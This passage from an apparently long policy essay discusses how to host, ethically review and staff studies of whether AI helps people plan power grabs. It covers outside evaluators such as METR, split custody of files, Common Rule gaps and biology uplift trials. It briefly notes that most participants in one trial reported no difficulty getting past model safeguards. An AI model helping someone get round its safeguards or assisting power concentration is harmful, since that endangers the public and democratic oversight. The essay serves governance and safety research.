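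The terms have since improved. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold.

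Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

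METR's two reviews partly answer the first complaint, because both contain conclusions that Anthropic would probably rather not read. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can still require some redactions. This arrangement may be reasonable for studying a company's safety practices, but it would be a bad way to study power grabs because the company could keep a copy of everything the team wrote.

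Power-grab studies would be harder to staff than METR's existing work. 80,000 Hours counts only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, working on extreme power concentration, so the people qualified to run, advise on and criticise a trial would probably know one another. A team can widen the pool by recruiting political scientists, auditors and former officials who have no ties to AI companies.

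Non-profits also attract thieves. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A file of coup plans would interest better-equipped attackers, including foreign intelligence services, and few universities or non-profits could keep them out for long.

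An outsider with an alarming result can publish it or take it to lawmakers, but neither obliges anyone to act. For example, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 about the Hugging Face break-in and wider patterns in the behaviour of AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Lawmakers could question a team that simulates power grabs in the same way, though part of the session would have to be closed.

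A deeper objection to outside evaluators is that others may be unable to check their judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about relying on such opaque judgement and notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. The science of political uplift is even newer, so a non-profit that called its trial alarming but couldn't say why would be asking for a great deal of trust. How much evidence it can safely release is a question about publication, but a host will start with more credibility if it has a record of reporting unwelcome findings and no stake in the result.

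### Bodies that answer to legislatures or courts

Many legislatures have their own auditors. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), for example, examines the executive branch on behalf of Congress. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. The GAO can demand records from federal agencies, and congressional committees can subpoena private companies. This independence and access to information make a legislative auditor an attractive host for a study of executive coups. Its findings would also go first to the legislature, which such a coup would weaken.

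Legislative auditors seldom test AI models, however, so they would have to hire from the same few dozen specialists and ask developers for access. They are also subject to political pressure, since the head of government's party may control the legislature, which can approve an executive coup. In the United States, Democrats retake Congress in January 2027, so an auditor that reported only to today's committee chairs would soon report to different ones. Reporting to the senior members of both parties avoids this problem and makes it harder for either party to suppress the result.

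Courts are poorly suited to running experiments, because they act on disputes that others bring to them and have no research staff. They could still help with a study that someone else runs, since a judge can hold documents under seal and decide whether a developer's redaction protects the public or only the developer. It would be sensible to name a court or an arbitrator for that purpose in the contract, before any dispute arises.

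A legislature can respond to an alarming result by holding hearings, withholding money or changing the law. These remedies are powerful but slow. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and by then the model used in the trial would be long out of date.

### Joint arrangements

Developers have the access, governments the authority and outsiders the independence, so the natural response is to combine them. A developer working with an executive institute is the wrong combination. It would be the easiest to arrange, has excellent access and could build secure facilities, but it brings together the two parties in one of nonplus's largest routes to extreme concentration of power, in which a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company.

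The case for that pairing is that a company and a government might restrain each other. A developer and a state can certainly be at odds. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself, fell into a dispute that Stead and Hobbs describe as a warning shot for how the risks of concentrated power will materialize. But a study can't count on such conflict, because companies want government contracts, governments can put pressure on companies, and a quarrel may end with one side giving way. A company in the middle of a quarrel might also be tempted to use an alarming finding against the government.

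An executive-coup study would be better run by a university or non-profit, with a developer supplying the model and a legislative auditor receiving the findings at the same time as the lead researchers. An executive institute could advise on security without seeing complete plans. For a study of company leaders, the institute could receive the findings instead of the auditor, as long as someone outside the executive also received them.

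Joint studies have drawbacks because more people know about the work, and each member may assume that another is checking the safeguards. Anthropic's misconfigured tests came from a partnership, and in at least one case neither side noticed the error for months. The lead organization should therefore name one person who can stop the study at any time, and no member should be able to block that decision.

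Much of this would be excessive for research at the bottom of the ladder. A refusal benchmark on a public model needs no secret files or special access, so a university can run it alone. A proxy task, such as organizing an imaginary festival, is nearly as simple. The choice of host becomes serious once a team works on a real component of a power grab, and it is most serious for a full-plan study.

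### Terms that make capture harder

The members of a joint study can divide custody of sensitive files so that no one of them can open the files alone. Cryptographers have standard ways of splitting a key among several holders. The choice of how many holders must agree is a compromise between theft and obstruction. Suppose each holder has a 2 per cent chance of letting its part reach a plotter, and a 10 per cent chance of refusing access when the researchers legitimately need it. If any two of three holders can open the files, the chance of a leak is

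$$P = 3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

P is the chance that at least two holders fail, and q is each holder's chance of failing. When q is 2 per cent, P is about 0.12 per cent. Setting q to 10 per cent in the same formula gives the chance of obstruction.

| Who can open the files | Chance of a leak | Chance of obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 2% | 10% |
| Two holders, both needed | 0.04% | 19% |
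| Any two of three holders | 0.12% | 2.8% |

In the full-plan example, where misuse adds 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm from leaks is 20 units with a single holder and about 1.2 units with the two-of-three arrangement. These figures assume that the holders fail independently. But if the developer and the executive institute each hold a part, a president and a chief executive who conspire can open everything. The developer and the institute should therefore hold at most one of the three parts between them.

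Split custody doesn't help if someone already has a complete copy. Participants who use a developer's model through its ordinary service send the developer everything they type, so the team should run the model on machines it controls. If the developer won't allow that, the team should give it only isolated components. Split custody also doesn't affect what participants remember, so it can reduce only part of p_m.

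The contract should set out publication rights and list what a member may remove, such as operational details and personal data. A member should have a fixed period to object, after which the researchers may publish. The terms of METR's November review are a good minimum because they let the researchers say that a redaction happened and whether a conclusion depended on it. A power-grab study needs more, because a developer or ministry could still veto publication in practice by redacting the main finding. The contract should send disputes to the court or arbitrator, and the team should announce the study before it has any results, so that people would notice if no report appeared.

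A member that pays for most of a trial can end it by withdrawing, even if the contract gives that member no veto. Researchers who hope for its next grant may also soften a conclusion without being asked. Both problems are less likely if there are several funders and none pays more than about a third. The funders should also commit the money before the first participant starts, because a half-finished trial leaves dangerous material behind without answering the research question.

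The final protection is to report an alarming result to more than one branch of government at once, so that no recipient has time to suppress it. In the United States, the recipients might be the Commerce Department, the GAO and senior members of both parties on a congressional committee. State officials could also be notified, particularly as none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In the United Kingdom, the report could go to AISI and a parliamentary committee with opposition members. It should describe the weakness and the precautions that would address it but leave out the plan, because any recipient could be working for a plotter.

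## Getting the study reviewed, and what review boards miss

Once a team has a host, it must find out whether an ethics board has to approve the study. In the United States, that depends on the Common Rule, a 1991 regulation that governs federally supported research on people (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, 2026). A board that follows the rule will look closely at how the study treats its participants. Even if it does this well, it can approve a study that produces a playbook, because most of the harm a playbook could do lies outside the board's remit.

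### Does the study have human subjects?

The rule applies only to research with human subjects. The US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them or intervening in their surroundings. A living person is also a subject if the researcher uses private information that identifies them. The trial of four-person covert organizations clearly qualifies, since the team gives some participants AI, watches what they do and compares their results with the other participants' results.

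An uplift study measures what people achieve, so those people are research subjects. An AI developer might object that it is studying the model and that the people merely operate it, which is a common attitude. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) observe in *Studying People to Study AI* that red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, treats those people as part of the evaluation pipeline. The objection is more plausible for a tabletop exercise. Former officials who explain how a ministry would respond to an unlawful order are giving information about the ministry, so a board could reasonably conclude that they are not subjects, even though a leaked remark might end a career.

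The rule also excludes authorized operational activities in support of intelligence, defense and other national security missions, and agency heads make the final decision on whether an activity is covered. An executive-branch institute could therefore label a coup study operational and skip ethics review. This arrangement is reasonable for most security work, but in a study of coups by the head of government, it lets that person's subordinates decide whether anyone reviews the work.

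### Is it exempt?

Some research on people is exempt from the rule, including *benign behavioral interventions*. The participants must be adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. HHS gives the example of playing an online game. If the records identify participants, either disclosing the records must pose no reasonable risk to participants' jobs, reputations or legal position, or a board must check the privacy protections.

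A short festival-planning task would probably qualify for exemption. The covert-organization trial would not, because it lasts for days, may teach lasting skills, and produces transcripts that could get someone fired. But a researcher in a hurry could describe it as an online game and treat it as exempt. The Association for Psychological Science's *Revision to the Common Rule* explains that many laboratory experiments that once needed review can now be exempt, and advises researchers who are unsure to consult their board. Anyone who asks participants to plan a power grab should follow that advice. A team that disguised a coup as a corporate reorganization would also lose the exemption, unless participants had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them.

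### What the board weighs

If the study is not exempt, the board must find that its design does not expose participants to unnecessary risk. This requirement applies to sample size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, where most fields use 0.05. To keep the same 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, a trial using the stricter threshold needs about 70 per cent more participants, or 170 people instead of 100. A board should ask whether the decision-maker needs that much certainty, since it requires another 70 people to practise conspiring.

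The board then weighs the remaining risks to participants against any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It also considers consent and legal exposure in this comparison. But under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks.

Without this restriction, a board could block a study of policing because its members disliked the laws that might follow, and it could easily block research on power grabs for similar reasons. But the restriction also makes the comparison of risks and benefits lopsided, because the board counts the importance of the knowledge as a benefit without counting the damage other people could do with it as a risk.

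A board that applied the rule to the letter would leave p_m·H, the expected harm from misuse, out of the formula for a study's value. In the invented example, at a 5 per cent chance of misuse, the full-plan study would then appear to be worth 15 instead of −35, and the component study 7 instead of 2. The board would therefore prefer the full-plan study, which is more likely to produce a playbook, however high the chance of misuse. Real boards don't calculate like this, and they might think the full-plan study harder on its participants, but the rule gives them no reason to choose the safer design to protect the public.

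Boards have more freedom to consider harm to outsiders when the harm is direct. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), from a committee that advises the US health secretary, recommends that boards consider serious risks to people who are not subjects. It suggests looking at a harm's probability, size, foreseeability and *causal proximity*, meaning how directly the harm comes from the research. One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders, which might directly stigmatize the families. If the study also led to a policy of forcing such families into boot-camp programmes, that harm would be too remote for the board to consider.

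By this test, a board could act if participants' files named a real activist, because a leak would immediately endanger that person. A coup by a stranger who stole the files would be too remote, because it depends on a chain of later events. A coup by a former participant who used the training is a harder case. SACHRP thinks boards may consider risks to the sexual partners of people in HIV-prevention trials, since participants who overestimate their protection may take more risks. A board could argue by analogy that it should consider what participants will do with what they learn. But the committee's recommendations are not binding, and it agrees that boards should not consider long-range effects.

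SACHRP also advises boards to rely on specialist committees where these exist, as they do for radiation and biosafety. Few if any universities have one for research that could produce plans to overthrow a government. An ethics board can invite outside experts, but the Common Rule does not allow those experts to vote.

### Studies that no board sees

| Study | Likely treatment under the Common Rule |
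|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark, or simulation with AI agents only | No human subjects, so no review |
| Short festival-planning task | Probably exempt |
| Tabletop exercise with officials | Depends on whether the information is about the officials |
| Component or full-plan trial with federal money | Full review of risks to participants |
| The same trial at a company with private money | No review required |

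A corruption simulation like Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's therefore needs no board's approval, even though its transcripts could help someone rehearse evasion.

Private money matters more, because it can let the most dangerous designs go unreviewed. Many universities apply the Common Rule to all their research, whoever pays for it. Federal law doesn't require a company to get ethics review for a privately funded trial of coup planning, though the company can hire a commercial ethics board. Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers in AI safety and ethics and heard that the lack of formal ethics review in companies and non-profits impedes studies of people, particularly high-risk ones. A manager at one non-profit funds student fellowships at universities instead, partly because universities provide ethical oversight. The lack of ethics boards therefore holds back only the organizations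 that want their studies reviewed.

### The dual-use rules are about biology

US policy on dual-use research does not provide a second check on simulated coups, because it covers only the life sciences. The White House approved a new version on 20 July 2026, replacing the 2024 policy, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal preparedness office. The full text bans federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous in specified ways (United States Government, 2026). The ban does not cover purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern.

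The policy was also incomplete in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives federal agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which ended on 17 November, but the policy's opening section gives them 180 days, which end in mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a compliance tracker with entries up to 16 November, still listed the policy among future changes. The policy still does not cover most private research, and the United States Government acknowledges that stopping dangerous experiments by everyone in the country would require further legislation.

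Parts of the procedure are worth copying. Researchers must state in writing whether their project could be dangerous. If it could, a panel of at least five experts at their institution works with them on a risk-benefit assessment. A single outside body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. Each year the outside body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declared harmless, which should discourage overly optimistic declarations. If an experiment enters the banned category, the researchers must stop and report it within 24 hours.

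Other parts would be dangerous in research on power grabs. Federal agencies set up the outside body. After consulting the White House science office and the president's national security adviser, agency heads can request a faster review for projects critical to national security. If the study were about executive coups, this would put the president's subordinates in charge of reviewing it.

British universities review security-sensitive research based on the material a researcher handles. Universities UK, which represents them, published guidance on such research in 2012 and revised it in 2019. Under the guidance, researchers declare the work through the ethics process, and the university stores the material securely and names someone to answer questions from the police. This process could bring a benchmark to a university's attention even if the study has no participants. But the guidance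 grew out of counter-terrorism law and mostly helps researchers hold extremist material without police mistaking them for extremists. It offers little help in deciding whether a team should create a dangerous plan.

Applicants to Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, complete an ethics self-assessment that covers potential misuse of their results. The European Commission's guidance on misuse mentions knowledge that could serve crime or terrorism and surveillance technology that could curtail civil liberties. Reviewers can ask for an independent adviser or limits on what the team releases. However, the screening relies heavily on applicants to notice the danger, and projects without EU money don't go through it.

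### Two experiments that review did not stop

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an outsider could slip security flaws into Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet. Using false names, they emailed Linux's maintainers a handful of patches, some of which would have introduced flaws. They planned to warn the maintainers before a bad patch went in.

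Wu and Lu did not consult an ethics board before the experiment because they did not think they were studying people. They went to the board afterward, and it gave them a letter stating that the work was not human research. Wu and Lu argued that they had studied the process for handling patches, not individuals, and had collected no personal information.

In April 2021 further patches from the same research group aroused suspicion, and the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the whole university. The university's computer science department suspended the research, and Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper. Linux developers then rechecked 435 contributions from the university and found most of them sound. They concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored the deliberately faulty patches. The study still wasted maintainers' time and damaged their trust,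 and the board's decision about definitions had not addressed either harm. A team that sent fake unlawful orders to real civil servants for a power-grab study could use the same argument, claiming to be studying the ministry's procedures.

The ethics board at the University of Zurich saw the problem in advance. In April 2024, the board of the arts and social sciences faculty considered a project on AI and political discussion. One part would test whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. The board called that part exceptionally challenging. Its non-binding advice to the researchers was to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

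The researchers ran the experiment without telling the forum's users, and broke its rule against undisclosed AI comments. Over about four months from November 2024, their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some written as if by a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers used another model to infer the user's age, gender and politics from old posts so that the argument could be tailored to that person. The forum's moderators said that the researchers had originally planned to use values-based arguments, and had switched to personalized ones without going back to the review board.

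The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The board said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. By then a draft had circulated claiming that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as human commenters, so withholding the paper could not keep the finding private.

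The Common Rule would have fixed part of this problem, because it makes a US board's decision binding and requires researchers to get approval before they change the study. But the rule would not have required the board to consider how a propagandist could use the result.

### Who else could ask about misuse

Stanford University has tried to close the gap by having participating grant programmes withhold funds until researchers complete an Ethics and Society Review. Researchers describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it, and a panel of faculty from several disciplines works through the answers with them. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, evaluated the first year, which covered 41 proposals to an AI grant programme. All the researchers who responded were willing to use the review again, and 58 per cent thought it had influenced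 their project's design, though with so few respondents the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent. The results show that researchers will tolerate such a review, but nobody has measured whether it prevents harm.

The Menlo Report, published by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2012, adapts the Belmont principles to computer research and adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. Under its guidance, researchers should consider everyone their work could harm, including people they never interact with. Wu and Lu would have had to consider the Linux maintainers and everyone who relies on their software. Researchers running a power-grab study would have to consider the public. No agency enforces the Menlo Report, so it is most useful when a panel or funder adopts it as a standard.

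Conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The security conference that had accepted the Minnesota paper later added a research ethics committee. The prospect of rejection may make researchers more careful, but a conference sees the work only after the experiment is over and its files have been created. A company that doesn't intend to publish can ignore conferences.

Funders can act earlier. In 2026 Longview Philanthropy offered grants, typically of $100,000 to $2 million a year, for work against extreme concentrations of power. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* tells applicants to consider how others could misuse their outputs and whether the work could worsen other extreme risks. It warns that people could misinterpret or politicize such work, and rules out partisan proposals and attempts to influence elections. For-profit grantees must release what they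 produce to the public before using it themselves, unless there are legitimate security concerns.

These are the right concerns, and they apply to benchmarks as much as to trials. But the application asks for only a 300-word project proposal, which is too short to assess how a coup experiment could be misused. A funder with criteria like these could make a grant for a component or full-plan study conditional on a separate panel's approval, much as Stanford does.

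### The cost of delay

AI companies release new models every few months, so a panel that takes half a year may approve a test of a model nobody uses any more. Experts raise a similar concern about biology in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), warning that limits on carefully regulated research could weaken preparation for outbreaks. Longview wants useful results in months rather than years. Delay would also favour developers with their own models and money, who could start immediately while universities waited. More of the research would then be done by the companies it is supposed to check.

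Ordinary ethics review appears to be a modest obstacle. Bo and colleagues asked 93 researchers what had kept them from doing studies with people. On a scale from 0 to 4, the researchers rated ethics compliance 1.0 on average, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. Technical researchers found ethics compliance more of an obstacle, rating it 1.6. The survey didn't measure the burden of a second review panel, and waiting for approval may have contributed to the lack of time.

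The acceptable delay depends on the study's design. Suppose a second review cuts the chance of misuse from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. In the invented example, this reduces expected harm by 5 units in the full-plan study, which has an expected benefit of 20, so the review is worthwhile unless the delay removes more than a quarter of that benefit. In the component study, it reduces expected harm by only 0.5 units, against an expected benefit of 12, so the review is not worthwhile if the delay removes more than about 4 per cent of the benefit. A one-page declaration and a single reviewer should be enough for a refusal benchmark on a public model.

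A university can refuse to recruit participants for a developer that won't accept review by the panel, and a funder or outside evaluator can set the same condition. None of them has any leverage over a developer that uses its own staff, money and model, and only legislation could require a review in that case. Exempting universities from review would only increase the number of unreviewed studies.

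### A second panel

A university doesn't need a change in federal law to create a dual-use panel. The Common Rule allows its officials to reject a study that the ethics board has approved, so they can promise not to let a component or full-plan study begin without the panel's consent. The ethics board would continue to protect participants. The panel would deal with everyone else, and should put questions like these to the team:

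- Which decision could the result change, and could a less dangerous design change it too?
- What could someone do with the finished files that they could not have done with public material on the baseline date?
- Who will see a complete plan, and does any of them command soldiers, police or a frontier model?
- What will participants have learned, and what could the least trustworthy of them do with it?
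- In which countries would a leaked plan be most likely to work, and has anyone from those countries commented on the study?
- What result would make the team stop, and whom would it tell within 24 hours?
- Which changes to the study must come back to the panel before the team makes them?
- Would the panel approve the same study if the imagined plotter belonged to the opposite political party?

The question about parties guards against the political vetoes that the Common Rule's restriction was meant to prevent. If members would answer differently when the plotter is on their own side, they are judging the study's politics rather than its hazards.

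Seven members could be enough for the panel. A scholar of coups and a former officer or senior civil servant could judge whether a plan was realistic, which AI researchers usually can't. The panel also needs an AI evaluator, an information security specialist and a constitutional lawyer. The sixth member should come from the ordinary ethics board, so that neither body assumes the other has dealt with a risk, and the seventh should be a member of the public with no connection to the university. If a plan might work in other countries, the panel should also take advice from someone who has lived through a coup or its aftermath.

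Employees of the developer, the funder and the current government should not vote on the study. If it concerns executive coups, a national academy or the legislature's auditor should appoint the board's members. The field is so small that the board's AI evaluator will probably know the research team, and should declare the connection. The other members should come from outside the field, so that its researchers cannot approve each other's experiments by themselves.

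The panel creates a risk, because seven more people will know about the study. Panel members can do most of their work from the protocol and sample tasks, without seeing any plan that participants write. The biology policy suggests nondisclosure agreements for reviewers. These make sense here too, as long as members remain free to warn a legislature if someone overrules the panel.

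## Recruiting and protecting people who are asked to plan harm

After reviewers approve a power-grab study, the team has to recruit participants. Choosing them is difficult because the people who would make the results most realistic are often the most dangerous to train.

### Novices or insiders

Novices are easy to find, and a team can split them into two similar groups without worrying much about differences in experience. Biologists also have good reason to study them, because far more people lack laboratory training than have it, and an AI that made novices competent would greatly enlarge the pool of possible attackers.

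That reason is weaker for power grabs, because the plotters Forethought worries about most are few and already have the soldiers, officials or models that a novice lacks. Four generals might succeed in running a covert organization even if four undergraduates with AI fail.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study at the research institute RAND, gives some idea of how much the choice of participants matters. Fifteen cells of three people played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack, some with AI and some with only the internet. Differences between the cells seemed to affect their scores more than access to AI did. Two cells with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI wrote the weakest and third-weakest plans. A cell skilled at getting round models' safeguards scored highest, though mainly because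 it read published research carefully. The judges also scored its plan without the formal discussion that lowered the other cells' scores.

One or two cells of each kind are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense. Much of the difficulty of a biological attack is the biology, which people don't learn from operational experience. Planning a power grab depends heavily on knowing how a ministry or a barracks works, so former officers and officials would probably do far better at it than students.

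Former officers would also learn more that they could use. A former colonel who learns that AI can do the work of a reluctant staff still has friends in uniform, while a student has nobody to command. Serving officers are an even worse choice because they have troops and may not feel free to refuse if a superior suggests that they volunteer.

The same problem arises when an organization recruits its own staff. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* used ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who gave written consent. Employees are convenient to recruit, but at an AI developer they are also the insiders who might attempt a real power grab.

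Experts are hard to recruit in any case. A co-author of the largest laboratory trial so far, writing for METR, expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run. Success is also harder to define when the task is new, and dual-use work needs closer oversight.

A sensible compromise is to have novices do the tasks and former officials judge the results. Mouton and colleagues had eight experts score the attack plans in their study, four for biology and four for security. In a power-grab study, each judge should see only one component of a plan, so that nobody reads all of it.

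If a study needs experts as participants, each of them can do two comparable tasks, one with AI and one without. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten of their participants alternate between working with and without AI. Comparing people with themselves takes fewer participants than comparing separate groups, but each participant practises planning harm twice.

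### Screening catches some people and wrongs others

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), all 100 participants were US citizens or permanent residents and passed a criminal background check. They signed nondisclosure agreements, were trained to handle dual-use and confidential information, and gave informed consent under an ethics board's procedures. The 50 biology experts also had to work in a secure building without their phones while a proctor watched their screens, because some of them were using a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

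A power-grab study should copy much of this, but a background check finds only people the authorities have already caught. An ambitious officer with a spotless record would pass. Questionnaires about violence or democracy are easy to fake, and anyone planning to misuse the study has a reason to fake them.

Screening also rejects many harmless people when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 would misuse what the study taught, and that screening rejects 80 per cent of such people and 10 per cent of everyone else. For every 1,000 applicants, it would reject about 100 harmless people and an average of 0.8 dangerous ones. In a study with 40 participants, the chance of admitting at least one dangerous person would fall from 3.9 to 0.9 per cent. Screening is worthwhile, but the team still has to prepare for the possibility that it admits a dangerous person.

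Screening rejects harmless people from some groups more often than others. A criminal-record check excludes more people from heavily policed communities. It would also exclude a dissident jailed by an authoritarian government for protesting, who may understand repression better than anyone on the research team. A citizenship rule excludes people from many of the countries where coups are most common. The team can reduce the unfairness by having someone read each record, check whether the offence is relevant to the study, and let the applicant explain. It should not ask which party applicants support, because party loyalty doesn't show that someone would join a coup, and a study that excluded one side's voters would be unlikely to convince people on that side.

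### Paying people to succeed

A real plotter has far more to gain than a participant paid by the hour. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that research on harmful tasks has to consider what AI does for determined attackers, whereas most research on people and AI measures the average improvement for ordinary users. A study that pays only by the hour may therefore underestimate the danger because its participants didn't try very hard. A large bonus for success would make them try harder.

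The bonus would also reward participants for ignoring their discomfort and making the plan more dangerous. It might tempt them to test an idea on a real official. A $5,000 bonus on top of $1,000 in wages could be almost impossible for a student to give up, and US rules require researchers to minimize undue influence when they ask for consent. If AI helped participants plan, the bonus would also be unfair, because those without AI would be less likely to win it.

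In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Participants who withdrew kept the wages they had earned and lost at most the bonus and future wages. In a power-grab study, researchers could pay a small bonus after each component, which participants would keep if they left later. Researchers could also have people with AI compete only against others with AI, and pay as much for a good way to detect a plot as for a good way to run one.

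### What earlier trials asked people to do

Mouton and colleagues asked the most of participants, whose cells had to plan a complete attack on behalf of groups such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. OpenAI asked directly for parts of harmful plans but based each part on a different biological agent, so the answers did not form a complete plan for a weapon. Zhang and colleagues set difficult questions in dual-use biology, including a design problem about building a new biological agent, but nobody had to play an attacker. Hong and colleagues used only harmless laboratory tasks that required skills also needed to make a virus.

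| Trial | Participants | Time | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 45, in 15 cells | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours each | Plans scored 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale (not significant) |
| OpenAI | 50 experts and 50 students | One session of up to 5 hours | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, out of 10 (not significant) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks, 39 four-hour sessions | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% without AI (not significant) |
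| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours for the longest task | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |

The two 2024 studies tested models that are long out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest, but their procedures are still useful. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an earlier exercise in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training used AI to explore how they might plan a biological attack. Later teams added comparison groups, and OpenAI also controlled much more strictly who took part.

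The trials differ in too many ways for the table to show whether planning harm produces different results from doing harmless work. But Hong's and Zhang's trials show that researchers can learn a good deal without asking anyone to plan an attack. In Hong's trial, the cells, bacteria and virus did not cause disease in people, and the tasks did not combine into anything hazardous. An ethics board approved the protocol, and outside experts assessed the risks of publishing the results. According to the METR account, the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and four people worked on it for over a year. The harmless design made the trial somewhat less realistic, since participants never had to join the steps into a single project.

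In Zhang's trial, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure is based on what participants wrote, so some may have had trouble without mentioning it. Even so, a team running a power-grab study can't count on a model's refusals to keep participants from learning something dangerous or reading something disturbing.

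### Distress and a changed view of oneself

The best-known evidence on how participants react to doing apparent harm comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who ran obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter then instructed them to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know that. In the first published version, 26 of 40 men continued to the highest setting, and many sweated, trembled or stuttered.

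Another psychologist, Diana Baumrind, objected that the experiment could damage people's self-respect and trust in authority. Milgram answered with a follow-up survey in which 84 per cent of respondents said they were glad to have taken part and about 1 per cent said they were sorry. The survey is somewhat reassuring, but people who have done something troubling may want to believe it was worthwhile. Gina Perry, who later studied Milgram's archive, found that many participants had gone home without learning that the shocks were fake.

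In 2009 Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiment that protected participants much better. Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the supposed victim first demands to be let out, because 79 per cent of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the end. Clinical psychologists interviewed volunteers beforehand, and Burger excluded 38 per cent of those interviewed. Participants were told at least three times that they could leave and keep their $50. The experimenter, also a clinical psychologist, had instructions to end the session at any sign of excessive stress, and participants learned within seconds of finishing that the shocks were fake. In the main version, 70 per cent were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's.

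Alan Elms, who had assisted Milgram, called Burger's replication "obedience lite", but a power-grab study could still borrow its early stopping point. Once a team of participants has done the step that usually decides whether a plot works, watching the team finish the plan may add little. Burger's heavy screening is harder to copy, because it leaves participants who are calmer than the public and probably calmer than plotters.

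Participants in a power-grab study would know that they were playing a role and that nobody was getting hurt, so they should be less distressed than Milgram's volunteers. But they would play the role for days, and some might find that they enjoyed it or were good at deciding whom to arrest. People who have lived through a coup would bring valuable knowledge but might find the work unbearable, so the team should show them a sample task and let them decide whether to take part.

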